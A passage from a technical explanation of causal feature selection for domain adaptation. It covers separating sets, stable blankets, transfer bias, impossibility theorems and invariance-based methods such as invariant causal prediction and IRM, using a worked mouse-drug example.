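No set that separates C1 from Y can contain any of the removed variables. Each child of Y that the intervention acts on is a collider between C1 and Y, so conditioning on that child or any of its descendants opens the path.

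Showing that the remaining variables block every path takes slightly more work. Let V be the first variable after C1 on some path to Y.

Suppose we removed V and, with it, everything downstream. The path cannot follow arrows forwards from V all the way to Y, because Y would then be a descendant of its own child. It must therefore meet an arrow pointing the other way, which makes V or one of its descendants a collider. Neither that collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set, so the path is blocked.

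Now suppose we kept V. If the path leaves V along an outgoing arrow, V blocks it. Otherwise the next variable, W, has an arrow into V. W cannot be Y, because V would then be a child of Y that the intervention acts on, and we would have removed it. W also cannot be a removed variable, because V is its descendant and we would have removed V too. So W is in the set, and it blocks the path because its arrow into V prevents it from being a collider there.

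The stable blanket contains every other separating set, so none of them can have a lower source risk when data are unlimited. Pfister and colleagues prove a similar result for the sets that keep the same conditional mean under every intervention allowed in their setting. For a single drug, a coincidence can still make a set with lower risk invariant. If a equals 8t, {X3} is invariant and has a risk of 0.222, while the stable blanket {X1} has a risk of 1.

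Pfister and colleagues, who introduced the term, use it for a smaller set than Kostin and colleagues do. They keep only Y's parents, its remaining children and the other parents of those children. The other variables add nothing, so both versions give the same predictions with unlimited data. For example, if the intervention acts on coughing, the smaller version leaves out both coughing and allergy. Pfister and colleagues also say that any set containing a variable dropped from the Markov blanket in this way is unstable, which is not quite right. A set containing only allergy is stable, though useless for predicting Y, because it leaves out coughing, the collider that would link allergy to Y.

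### Causal, invariant and predictive features

The smaller version of the stable blanket always contains Y's parents and lies inside the Markov blanket. It equals the Markov blanket when there is no intervention, and contains only Y's parents when the intervention acts on every variable except Y.

Kostin and colleagues give an example in which the three sets differ. The outcome is the sum of two causes and a noise term, and it has two effects, each equal to the outcome plus noise. All the noise terms have variance 1. The intervention shifts both causes and one of the effects.

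| Feature set | Members | Source risk | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | both causes | 1 | yes |
| Stable blanket | both causes, unshifted effect | 1/2 | yes |
| Markov blanket | both causes, both effects | 1/3 | no |

Using only the causes would be safe but would double the risk compared with the stable blanket. The Markov blanket predicts best in the source domain but loses the guarantee for the target domain.

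Several researchers have used invariance in the opposite direction, to discover causes by looking for feature sets that stay invariant across many domains. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that, with enough different interventions, the parents are the only invariant set. Patel proves that this claim is too strong. Once the set contains the parents, adding any variable that is not a descendant of Y leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the larger set is also invariant. The parents are the smallest invariant set only if the interventions meet two conditions.

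The first condition is that every set containing a descendant of Y changes its relation to Y in some domain. The second is that every set missing a parent of Y also changes its relation to Y in some domain. In the mouse example, either condition can fail without the other. A drug that acts only on X1 violates the first because {X1, X3} is invariant, and a drug that acts only on X3 violates the second because the empty set is invariant. When the drug acts on both and there is no cancellation, the only invariant set is {X1}, which consists of Y's one measured cause.

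The outcome's parents and Markov blanket depend only on how the system works, but its stable blanket also depends on the intervention. A laboratory that moves on to a second drug can therefore keep the same parents and Markov blanket but has to work out the stable blanket again.

With hidden confounders, there may be no single largest separating set. Kostin and colleagues note that d features can have as many as 2^(d/4) separating sets to which nothing more can be added. With 40 features, that is up to 1,024 sets, and the laboratory would have to choose among them even if it knew the whole graph.

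## Transfer bias and why more data does not remove it

When a drug acts on both X1 and X3, {X1} is the only separating set, but a laboratory that ranks feature sets by source risk will choose {X3} or {X1, X3}. How much this choice worsens predictions under the drug depends on what the drug does to X3.

### Two kinds of bias

Let V stand for all the measured features and A for those the model uses. Under squared error, the best prediction from A is f₀(A) = E(Y | A, C1 = 0) in the source domain and f₁(A) = E(Y | A, C1 = 1) in the target domain. The laboratory has no Y values from treated mice, so it can't estimate f₁ directly and uses f₀ for treated mice too. Magliacane and colleagues compare this with f₁(V), the best possible prediction for treated mice from everything measured, and split the difference into two parts:

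f₁(V) − f₀(A) = [f₁(A) − f₀(A)] + [f₁(V) − f₁(A)]

total bias = transfer bias + incomplete information bias

Transfer bias comes from applying a relation learned in the source domain to the target domain, and is zero for any invariant feature set. Leaving variables out causes incomplete information bias, unless the selected feature set A already contains everything useful for predicting Y in the target domain. Using all the variables removes the incomplete information bias but may introduce transfer bias.

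Both biases are functions of the readings, so they can differ from mouse to mouse. To see what they add to the risk, we square them and average over the treated mice. No cross term appears, because among treated mice with the same A, the transfer bias is constant and the incomplete information bias averages to zero. Therefore

target risk = risk of f₁(V) + mean squared incomplete information bias + mean squared transfer bias

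Magliacane and colleagues state their decomposition for unlimited data. With a finite sample, the laboratory can only estimate f₀, which adds estimation error.

They also conclude that a separating set has the same risk in both domains, so the laboratory could estimate its target risk from the untreated mice. This needs a further condition, because the spread of Y around the prediction may depend on A. Suppose the equation for Y were Y = X1 + X1·N_Y. Then {X1} would still be a separating set and X1 would still be the best prediction in both domains, but the error would have variance X1², which averages 1 in untreated mice and 1 + a² in treated ones. An invariant set therefore guarantees the best prediction from its features, but not the same risk in both domains. In the running example the two risks are equal because the noise has the same variance for every mouse.

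### The treated mice

The laboratory's model with both features predicts Y as 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X3. Treatment raises X3 by t for any given Y, so the best prediction in treated mice is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·(X3 − t). The transfer bias is therefore −0.8t for every mouse. Because the model uses both features, its target risk is the source risk of 0.2 plus the squared bias, or 0.2 + 0.64t². If t is 5, the target risk is 16.2, which is 81 times the source risk.

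When X1 is the only feature, the transfer bias is zero. The incomplete information bias is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·(X3 − t) − X1, which simplifies to 0.8·(N_Y + N_3) and has a mean square of 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8. The target risk is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for any a and t.

The same calculation for all four feature sets gives the following, where each target risk is 0.2 plus the two squared biases:

| Feature set | Source risk | Squared incomplete information bias | Squared transfer bias | Target risk if a = 1, t = 5 |
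|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.8 | a² | 3 |
| {X1} | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| {X3} | 0.222 | 0.022 | (8t − a)²/81 | 19.0 |
| {X1, X3} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64t² | 16.2 |

With these shifts, the two sets with the lowest source risk have the highest target risk. The laboratory would do better to ignore both readings and predict the untreated average for every treated mouse.

A small shift has the opposite result. The risks of {X1} and {X1, X3} are equal when 0.64t² = 0.8, which is at a t of about 1.12, and below that the model with both features is better. This threshold has a simple meaning. If N_3 has variance v, the model gives X3 a weight of 1/(1 + v), and its target risk is

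v/(1 + v) + t²/(1 + v)²

This exceeds 1 when t² is greater than 1 + v, the variance of X3 among untreated mice with the same X1. Including X3 therefore makes predictions worse once the drug shifts it by more than one standard deviation of this variation. The threshold is 3.3 when v is 10, but only 1.12 when v is 0.25, as in the example. When X3 is a closer copy of Y, a smaller shift does harm because the model gives X3 more weight.

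*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) covers linear models in which every feature is an effect of Y and the intervention shifts the features' means. It proves that least squares fitted to the source domain has a target risk equal to the lowest possible risk plus a term that grows with the square of the shift. In one example, an intervention moves three such features from a shift of +1 in the source domain to −1 in the target domain. The source model's risk rises from 0.04 in the source domain to 2.6 in the target domain, whereas always predicting the mean of Y has a risk of 0.2 in both.

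The pattern extends to linear models that mix causes and effects, provided there are no hidden confounders. Kostin and colleagues show that, for shifts of overall size t, a separating set has the same risk in both domains, while any other set has an additional target risk of order t². The exceptions are coincidences such as a = 8t, where {X3} has no transfer bias.

An intervention can also make predictions worse without changing any variable's mean. Suppose the drug doesn't affect X1 but stops X3 from depending on Y, so that X3 becomes independent noise with mean 0 and variance s². The best prediction for treated mice is then X1, with a risk of 1. The model with both features has an error of 0.8·X1 + N_Y − 0.8·X3, so its risk is 1.64 + 0.64s². Even when s = 0, this is higher than the risk of using X1 alone, because the model gives X1 a weight of only 0.2.

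If s is 1.5, X3 has the same distribution in treated and untreated mice, and the risk is 3.08. The transfer bias, 0.8·(X1 − X3), averages to zero over treated mice, so the model's predictions would be right on average and the error would show up only in individual mice.

### When the error has no limit

Magliacane and colleagues warn that ignoring causal structure can lead to "arbitrarily bad predictions", even with unlimited data. Their argument has four premises:

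1. The analyst selects features by source risk.
2. The intervention changes the mean of Y given the selected features.
3. Nothing limits the size of that change.
4. Nothing limits the loss from a single bad prediction.

For the mice, the conclusion follows directly, since 0.64t² exceeds any number if t is large enough. But each premise can fail.

Selecting by source risk is harmless if the intervention does not change how the selected variables relate to Y. For example, if the drug acted only on X1, a laboratory with many mice would choose {X1, X3}, which would then be a separating set.

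A laboratory with ten mice would choose {X3}, which is not a separating set. But if a drug raised X1 by a, the transfer bias would be only a/9, so even an increase of 5 would add 0.31 to the risk.

The mean of Y given the features can change without a shift in level. If the drug only made X3 noisier, raising the variance of N_3 from 0.25 to w, the best weights on X1 and X3 would change. The laboratory's model would keep its old weights, so its risk would be 0.04 + 0.64w, which exceeds 1 when w is above 1.5 and also has no upper limit.

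The third premise is the most doubtful for a real drug, because no drug can raise a living mouse's cell counts without limit. If the laboratory knew that t lay between −1 and 1, it would also know that the model with both features has a risk of at most 0.84, and it should use that model.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the best predictor from an invariant set has the lowest worst-case squared error over essentially every distribution that keeps the relation between Y and that set. These distributions allow X3 to change in any way and by any amount. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use {X1} when a laboratory cannot rule out any change in X3, but a weaker reason when it knows roughly how strong its drug is.

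The last premise depends on the loss function. Squared error has no upper limit, although a laboratory could impose one by limiting predictions to the physiologically possible range. Classification usually uses 0-1 loss, the share of wrong answers, which cannot exceed 100%.

The failure can be severe even when the loss is limited. Suppose a mouse is either ill or healthy. An exposure that causes the illness matches the mouse's true state 75% of the time, a test that responds to the illness matches it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the test is right three times as often as the exposure (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075). The best classifier that uses both features therefore always follows the test and is 90% accurate.

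Now suppose an intervention reverses how the test responds, so that it agrees with the true state only 10% of the time. The classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and using the exposure alone would still give 75%. Predicting the opposite of the test's result would be right 90% of the time, so the test is as informative as before, and the entire loss comes from applying the old relation in the new domain.

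An unbounded loss is therefore needed for arbitrarily bad predictions, but not for predictions that are worse than useless.

### More untreated mice

The claim that more data doesn't help depends on which data the laboratory collects more of. Additional untreated mice reduce the estimation error in f₀, and nothing else. With n untreated mice and means known to be zero in the source domain, the model with both features has an expected target risk of

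0.2 + 0.64t² + 0.2 × (2 + a² + 0.8t²)/(n − 3)

Only the last term depends on n. It is larger than the corresponding term in the source domain, because errors in the coefficients matter more when the readings are further from zero. For X1 alone, the expected target risk is 1 + (1 + a²)/(n − 2). With a = 1 and t = 5, the figures are:

| Untreated mice | {X1, X3}, source risk | {X1, X3}, target risk | {X1}, target risk |
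|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.257 | 16.86 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.204 | 16.25 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 16.20 | 1.00 |

Increasing the sample from 10 to 10,000 mice lowers the larger model's target risk by about 4% but does not change the transfer bias. A more flexible model would not help either, because with unlimited data it would learn the same f₀, which is already the best possible predictor for untreated mice.

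In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes the same point about empirical risk minimization (ERM), which fits a model by minimizing its average error on the training data. More data from one environment only brings ERM closer to the predictor with the lowest risk in that environment.

No amount of data from untreated mice can show which feature sets are safe, as Kostin and colleagues observe, because invariance depends partly on the target domain.

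### Treated mice without labels

The laboratory also has readings of X1 and X3 from treated mice. The average difference between X3 and X1 is zero in untreated mice and t in treated mice, because Y equals X1 plus noise, and X3 equals Y plus noise, with t added in treated mice. The laboratory can therefore estimate t without any Y values from treated mice and subtract the estimate from X3. With only ten unlabelled treated mice used to estimate t, the corrected model would have a risk of about 0.28 on further treated mice, well below the risk of 1 from X1 alone.

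The correction relies on knowing where the drug acts. Compare the original drug, which adds t to X3, with another that adds t to Y:

- Drug acting on X3: Y = X1 + N_Y and X3 = Y + t + N_3
- Drug acting on Y: Y = X1 + t + N_Y and X3 = Y + N_3

In both cases X3 = X1 + t + N_Y + N_3, and we can let the drugs have the same effect on X1. The joint distribution of X1 and X3 is then identical under the two drugs, so no number of unlabelled treated mice could distinguish them. The target risks are very different:

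| Model | Drug acts on X3 | Drug acts on Y |
|---|---|---|
| {X1} | 1 | 1 + t² |
| {X1, X3} | 0.2 + 0.64t² | 0.2 + 0.04t² |
| {X1, X3}, subtracting t from X3 | 0.2 | 0.2 + t² |

If t is 5 and the drug acts on Y, the model with both features has a risk of only 1.2, because X3 still measures Y accurately and so reflects most of the change that the drug causes. X1 does not reflect this change, and the model that uses only X1 has a risk of 26. Subtracting t from X3 would remove the signal needed to predict Y accurately and raise the risk of the model with both features to 25.2.

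No method can avoid the problem. For any pair of readings, the best predictions under the two drugs differ by exactly t, so the squared distances from any prediction to these two add up to at least t²/2. Since the readings have the same distribution under both drugs, a method's risk must exceed the minimum of 0.2 by at least t²/4 under at least one drug. With t = 5, that means a risk of at least 6.45.

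Chen and Bühlmann give a similar example with a single feature, X = 2Y plus noise, whose mean is 3 in the target domain. An intervention could have raised Y by 1.5, raised X by 3, or raised both by 1, and the distribution of X would be the same each time. They also study domain invariant projection, a method that uses unlabelled target data and only allows combinations of features that have the same average in both domains. The method assumes that the intervention leaves Y alone. In the example with three shifted effects, where this is true, it lowers the target risk from the source model's 2.6 to 0.086. In another example, where the intervention also shifts Y, its target risk is 4.066, compared with 0.2 for the source model.

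Knowing that the drug doesn't act on Y is not enough to justify subtracting t. The drug might stop X3 from depending on Y and make it depend on X1 instead, with X3 = X1 + t plus independent noise of variance 1.25. The unlabelled readings would again look the same, but X3 would add no information about Y, and the corrected model would have a risk of 1.8 instead of 0.2. Magliacane and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every conditional independence involving Y in the source domain also holds in the target domain. In untreated mice, X1 and X3 are independent given Y, which would no longer be true if the drug made X3 depend directly on X1. Using X1 alone would have a risk of 1 even in this case, so it is the safer choice for a laboratory that trusts the equation for Y but not its knowledge of X3.

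Matching distributions between the domains does not remove the need for such assumptions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that a model can fail to transfer even if it has a low source error and its learned features have the same distribution in both domains. The same happens with the mice when the drug replaces X3 with noise of variance 2.25. X3 then has the same distribution in both domains, but a model that uses only X3 has a risk of 0.222 in the source domain and 3.78 in the target domain.

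### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a general result by a similar argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Their learner receives arbitrarily many labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and must classify cases from the target domain as 0 or 1.

In their simplest construction, the cases are points on a line, with source cases at odd multiples of a tiny step and target cases at even multiples, so the two sets alternate. Every source case has the label 0. The target cases could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner would receive the same data either way. Any label it gives a target case is wrong under one of these possibilities, so its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 1, and at least one is a half or more.

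The theorem built on this construction shows that, for every learner and sample size, some labelling of the target cases gives the learner at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

Both labellings satisfy covariate shift because no case occurs in both domains, so none can change its label. The theorem therefore shows that covariate shift and similar-looking inputs together do not guarantee success. A companion theorem shows the same for covariate shift and the existence of a simple classifier that does well in both domains. Similar-looking inputs and the existence of such a classifier are enough together, with or without covariate shift.

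To test importance weighting, the paper also compares two problems in which the learner would see essentially the same data. The source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are labelled 1 except those in a short stretch near the upper end, which are labelled 0. The target cases all lie between that stretch and 1. The classifier can only choose a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. Fitted to the source cases, it puts the cut-off where the 0 labels begin, so it predicts 0 in the target region, where the source labels are 1. Weighting the source cases to resemble the target cases makes it predict 1 there. If the target labels are 1, weighting reduces the error rate on the target cases from 100% to zero, but if they are 0, it raises the error rate from zero to 100%.

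These are worst cases, and the interleaved points are an extreme one. In most real problems, neighbouring cases tend to have similar labels, so a method that assumes this often succeeds. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings in which, given the right assumptions, most of the sample can be unlabelled target cases and the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

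For the mice, a causal assumption does this. If no arrow runs from C1 to Y, the laboratory can exclude the drug that acts on Y, and X1 has a risk of 1 for every remaining drug. Ben-David and colleagues end by calling for new assumptions, based on expert knowledge of a field, about how domains are related. A causal graph is one way to write down such knowledge. Magliacane and colleagues note that their assumption becomes easier to accept as the laboratory measures more of the relevant variables. For instance, if the drug changes Y through a hormone, measuring the hormone replaces a direct arrow from C1 to Y with a path that the laboratory can block.

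### Treated mice with labels

With Y values from treated mice, the laboratory can estimate f₁ directly, which removes the transfer bias. A model fitted to enough labelled treated mice would have a risk close to 0.2, whether the drug acted on X3, on Y or on both.

A few labels can be enough to detect a large transfer bias, and Kostin and colleagues show that the number needed falls as the shift grows. With t = 5, the source model's prediction for a treated mouse would be too high by 4 on average if the drug acted on X3, and too low by 1 if it acted on Y. The error has a standard deviation of only 0.45 in either case, so measuring Y in one treated mouse would almost certainly show which of the two drugs the laboratory had.

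## Finding predictors that survive the intervention

A laboratory without labelled treated mice has to choose features using what it knows or can infer about the causal graph. If it knows the whole graph and every variable the drug acts on, it can list the separating sets and pick the one with the lowest source risk. Every separating set has zero transfer bias, so the laboratory only has to minimize the incomplete information bias.

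When the drug acts on both X1 and X3, the list contains only {X1}. If the drug acted on X1 alone, the list would also include {X1, X3}, and a laboratory with plenty of mice would pick that set.

This procedure works only if the separating set with the lowest source risk also has the lowest target risk. This can fail because an invariant set can have different risks in the two domains. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that the condition holds when there are no hidden confounders. Given the stable blanket, the other variables that a separating set may contain add no information about Y in any domain, so the stable blanket is the best separating set in both. With hidden confounders, there may be several largest separating sets, and the one with the lowest source risk may not have the lowest target risk if the spread of Y depends on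 the features.

Kühne and colleagues consider predictions that people try to influence, in which the person being scored intervenes. One of their examples is American credit scoring. Scores have traditionally counted "authorized-user" accounts, which an applicant may use without being liable for the debt, as if they were the applicant's own. Companies began selling places on strangers' well-kept accounts, which improved an applicant's record without changing how reliably the applicant repaid loans. The scoring company FICO knew which variable people were manipulating, and announced in 2007 that its next model would leave it out. After warnings that leaving it out might break a rule about accounts shared by spouses, FICO kept the variable but reduced its weight. Omitting the variable makes no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but significantly reduces accuracy for applicants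 with two or fewer accounts of their own.

An analyst often knows only part of the graph. In the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, one symptom may or may not differ between the two populations. The causes of the cancer form a separating set either way, but the causes plus that symptom form one only if the symptom doesn't differ. An analyst who wants a guarantee needs a set that separates C1 from Y in every graph still possible, which here means using the causes alone.

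### What the data can show when the graph is unknown

The method of Magliacane and colleagues applies the same rule when the laboratory knows neither the graph nor which variables the drug acts on. The method uses statistical tests to rule out graphs. The laboratory can't test invariance directly without Y values from treated mice, so it has to infer the answer from tests it can run.

Varied source data make more of these tests possible. Magliacane and colleagues use "context variable" for anything that describes the circumstances of a measurement, such as a drug dose, a gene knockout or the laboratory that took it. C1 is one. Suppose some of the mice that did not get the first drug got a second one, and the laboratory measured Y in them. A second context variable, C2, is 1 for these mice and 0 for the rest. These mice belong to the source data because C1 is 0 for them.

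The method makes three assumptions about context variables:

1. No measured trait causes a context variable.
2. No hidden confounder affects both a trait and a context variable.
3. Context variables do not cause one another, but they share a hidden common cause.

The first two assumptions hold if the experimenters assign treatments without looking at the mice. The third allows the experimental design to make treatments depend on each other, as when no mouse gets both drugs. Magliacane and colleagues consider the first assumption the crucial one and say that the other two could be dropped in some applications.

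Three further assumptions connect the domains:

1. The data from all domains together are faithful to a single graph that includes the context variables.
2. Any conditional independence that involves Y and holds in the source domain also holds in the target domain.
3. C1 has no direct effect on Y.

The second requirement is weaker than requiring the drug to leave every arrow between the traits in place. The drug may also remove arrows, as a surgical intervention does, but it may not create new dependences involving Y.

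The laboratory can sometimes check that C1 has no direct effect on Y. A drug that acted directly on Y would also change Y's effects, even among mice with the same values of Y's causes. So if C1 is independent of some descendant of Y, given variables that are not descendants of Y, no arrow runs from C1 to Y. A drug that acted only on X1 would pass this check, because treated and untreated mice with the same X1 would have the same distribution of X3. The drug in the running example cannot pass it, because it shifts X3 directly.

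The authors' conference poster sorts independence statements by whether the laboratory can test them:

- If a statement does not mention Y, the laboratory can test it on all the mice.
- If it mentions Y and holds C1 fixed, the source mice are enough.
- If it mentions Y but does not hold C1 fixed, as in "Y is independent of C1 given X1", the laboratory cannot test it and has to derive it.

In the second case, data from the source mice are enough. By assumption, any independence found in them also holds in the treated mice, so it holds given C1. Under faithfulness, it then implies a corresponding separation in the graph. A dependence in the source mice implies a dependence given C1 without any assumption about the treated mice.

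### The algorithm

The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate the source risk of every subset of the features and sort the subsets, lowest risk first.
2. Going down the list, ask a logic solver whether the test results and the assumptions prove that the subset separates C1 from Y.
3. Use the first subset for which there is a proof, and fit the predictor to the source data.
4. If no subset passes, make no prediction.

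The solver proves that a subset separates C1 from Y if this holds in every graph that fits the evidence, and disproves it if this holds in none of them. If the subset separates C1 from Y in only some of these graphs, the solver finds neither a proof nor a disproof, and the method moves on to the next subset.

Real test results contain errors and may contradict one another, in which case no graph fits them all. The solver therefore takes a weight for each result and returns a confidence that the subset is separating. The method accepts the subset if this confidence is positive. If the independence tests become reliable as the sample grows, the probability of misjudging a subset goes to zero.

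The selected features may still have a different distribution in the target domain, a problem called covariate shift. Magliacane and colleagues advise using a regression method that works well under such a shift.

### How a second drug identifies X1

Without the second drug, this method would make no prediction for the mice. In untreated mice, X1 and X3 are independent given Y. This fits the true graph, X1 → Y → X3, but it equally fits the reverse chain, X3 → Y → X1, and a fork in which Y causes both. In treated mice, the laboratory would see that the drug changes X1 and X3, which is possible in all three graphs. The separating set is {X1} in the true graph, {X3} in the reverse chain and the empty set in the fork, so no single set works in all three.

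Example 2 in Magliacane and colleagues' paper shows how C2 can settle the matter. It starts from three test results in the source domain:

- C2 and Y are independent given X1.
- C2 and Y are dependent if we do not condition on anything.
- C2 and X3 are independent given Y.

A second drug that raised X1 by a fixed amount would produce all three. It would raise Y on average, but it would make no difference to Y among mice with the same X1, or to X3 among mice with the same Y.

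The first two results establish that X1 causes Y. The second drug affects Y, and conditioning on X1 removes the dependence between C2 and Y, so the effect must pass through X1. If Y caused X1, X1 would be a collider between C2 and Y, and the two would be independent without conditioning. If X1 and Y shared a hidden confounder, conditioning on X1 would open the path through the confounder and leave C2 and Y dependent. This leaves only C2 → X1 → Y, with no hidden confounder between X1 and Y.

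The dependence between C2 and Y is essential because, without it, the second drug might have no effect, and the two independences would then hold regardless of the arrows between the traits.

The third result is needed to rule out X3 as a cause of Y, which could let the first drug affect Y through X3 and bypass X1. If X3 were a step on the way from X1 to Y, the second drug would change X3 before it changed Y, and conditioning on Y would not remove the dependence between C2 and X3. If X3 were instead a separate cause of Y, then Y would be a collider between X1 and X3, and conditioning on it would make C2 and X3 dependent. Both possibilities contradict the third result, so the first drug can affect Y only through X1, and {X1} is a separating set in every graph that remains.

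The algorithm first tries {X1, X3}, which has the lowest source risk, and then {X3}. To judge these sets, the laboratory can test, without any Y values, whether C1 and X3 are independent given X1. They are dependent when t is not zero, so the first drug must act on X3 directly. That makes X3 a collider between C1 and Y and rules out both sets. The algorithm reaches {X1} on its third attempt and predicts with a risk of 1.

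If t were zero, the same test would find independence. The solver could then prove that {X1, X3} is separating, and the laboratory would get a risk of 0.2. The unlabelled treated mice allow the method to keep X3 when the drug does not affect it.

### Tests on simulated data and on knockout mice

Magliacane and colleagues compared their method with the random-forest baseline, which considers only source risk, on 200 randomly generated linear models. Each model had three ordinary variables, two context variables and up to two hidden confounders. With large interventions and 1,000 cases for each experimental condition, the method gave an answer for 121 of the models, and its errors on those were generally smaller than the baseline's.

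When the interventions were a tenth of their original size, the method did worse than the baseline. This fits the mouse example, where keeping X3 gives better predictions if the drug shifts it only slightly. The method also did much worse with 100 cases per condition than with 1,000, because its independence tests were less reliable.

The simulations favoured the method in one respect, because Magliacane and colleagues generated data that satisfied its main assumptions, including that C1 has no direct effect on Y. These assumptions may not hold in real data.

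To test the method on real data, they used blood measurements from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which studies mice with single genes knocked out. The data covered 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 knockouts. They drew on 16 traits to make 1,000 small problems, each with three traits, two knockouts and the ordinary mice. In each problem, they hid one trait in one of the knockout groups and tried to predict it. The method made no prediction in 170 problems and performed about as well as the baseline in the other 830. They conclude in the poster that the results on real data need improvement.

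Small samples are one likely reason. With 10 mutants and 441 ordinary mice, a standard test at the 5% level would detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations between their means only about 80% of the time, and it would miss smaller differences more often. If a test misses a dependence, the method can treat it as independence and accept a feature set that is not separating.

The assumption that C1 has no direct effect on Y is also harder to defend here than for gene expression, because a knockout could change a blood trait by many routes. With only three traits in each problem, some of these routes will probably bypass the other two traits. When they do, no separating set exists, and the method should not make a prediction.

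The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. The implementation could handle about seven variables on a laptop. Even without hidden confounders, there are more than a billion possible causal graphs for seven variables.

### Comparing several source domains

A simpler approach is to look for feature sets whose relation to Y is the same in several source domains. The laboratory has Y values from both untreated mice and mice that got the second drug, so it can test this directly without a logic solver.

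Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016 to discover the causes of an outcome Y. The method tests every feature set for invariance across the source domains and returns only the features that appear in every set that passes. If there are no hidden confounders, Y's parents are an invariant set. A test at the 5% level will accept this set at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the result can contain only parents.

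Even with this guarantee, the method may find no parents. If the second drug acts on X1, then {X1} and {X1, X3} pass the test, and the method correctly returns X1. But if the drug acts only on X3, then {X1} and the empty set pass, and the method returns nothing because they have no features in common. Gu, Fang and colleagues note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) that the method often returns no features when the source domains contain too few interventions.

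This caution is useful for discovering causes, but it can discard good predictors. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues look for an invariant set to use for prediction, and Kühne and colleagues describe a version that chooses the most predictive of the sets that pass. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also show that using an invariant set can lower the average error over new domains, not only the worst-case error. In their example, an effect of Y equals Y times a coefficient, plus noise, and the coefficient varies at random from domain to domain. If the coefficients average zero, leaving the effect out gives a lower average error than fitting one model with all the features to the pooled data. If their average is not zero, leaving the effect out still gives a lower average error once the coefficients vary enough.

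Choosing a single set of predictors makes the prediction depend heavily on one test result. Pfister and colleagues' stabilized regression instead averages the predictions from all sets that pass the invariance test and predict well.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns a transformation of the inputs, rather than selecting a subset of them, so that the same final predictor is optimal in every source domain. This suits images, where no single pixel is a meaningful feature. The usual implementation adds a penalty for each domain to the average error. The penalty grows with how much the error in that domain could be reduced by multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1. For squared error, the penalty on a predictor f is proportional to the square of E[f·(Y − f)], so it is zero if the average product of the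 predictions and their errors is zero in each domain.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared IRM with ERM on three image benchmarks, each with a misleading cue. In one, the model has to recognize a bird's type, and the misleading cue is the background. On the group of images where each model did worst, IRM's accuracy was 6 or 7 percentage points higher than ERM's when the training environments were not very diverse, and 1 to 8 points higher when they were more diverse.

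### From stable in the sources to stable in the target

To predict in a new domain, all of these methods also assume that a relation that is stable across the source domains will be stable in the target domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues distinguish this assumption from stability across the sources, which the laboratory can test. They call the assumption strong, but believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen domain without something like it. The laboratory would need labels from the target domain to test it.

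Example 2 violates this assumption. The second drug acts only on X1, so the best prediction from both features is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X3 whether or not a mouse has received it. {X1, X3} therefore passes the invariance test, and the laboratory would use it because it is the most predictive set that passes. The first drug then shifts X3 and introduces the transfer bias that using {X1} alone would have avoided.

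IRM would make the same mistake. The ERM predictor's error is 0.2·N_Y − 0.8·N_3, and the average product of this error and the prediction is 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 in both source domains. The penalty is therefore zero, so IRM would keep the ERM solution. In a domain where a drug shifted X3 by t and left X1 alone, the average product would be −0.64t² and the penalty would no longer be zero, but the source data contain no such domain.

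The d-separation rule shows when the assumption is safe. Suppose the source interventions together act on every variable that the target intervention acts on. Then any open path from C1 to Y has a counterpart that starts from a source context variable and enters through the same trait. The invariance tests will detect this counterpart if the data are faithful to the graph and there are enough of them. A laboratory planning its source experiments should therefore try to shift the traits it expects the new drug to shift, even if it has to use other drugs.

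Kühne and colleagues tested the approach on a "light tunnel", a physical device with a coloured lamp and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a binary outcome derived from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent could interfere with the sensors at the third position. According to the device's published causal graph, only the lamp settings should be used as predictors. But the readings at different positions were dependent even given the same lamp settings, which should not happen if that graph is correct. Kühne and colleagues suspected a hidden confounder, such as background light, which would make the sensors at the second position useful too.

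A version of stabilized regression for classification was given data from three training environments but no graph. It selected the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors. Its error was lower than that of the predictor based on the published graph and, under strong interference, also lower than that of a model using all the variables. The published graph was incomplete, so the predictor based on it was safe but weaker than necessary.

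Magliacane and colleagues do not need to assume that stability across the sources extends to the target, because readings from the unlabelled treated mice show whether the drug acts on X3. However, they need those readings before choosing the features. A laboratory that must fix its model before any mouse receives the new drug can use only invariance across the sources.

### Searching among many variables

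Testing every feature set is impractical with more than a few dozen variables. Gu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data from two domains, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same best linear coefficients in both, with at least one of them nonzero. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of features.

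Ordinary feature selection can avoid such barriers by using the lasso, which can predict well in the source domain without finding exactly the right features. Gu and colleagues show that invariant prediction has no equally general way to avoid them, since even a reasonably accurate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. Their method is fast only under additional conditions. It penalizes each feature according to how much the predictions could vary across domains if the model included it.

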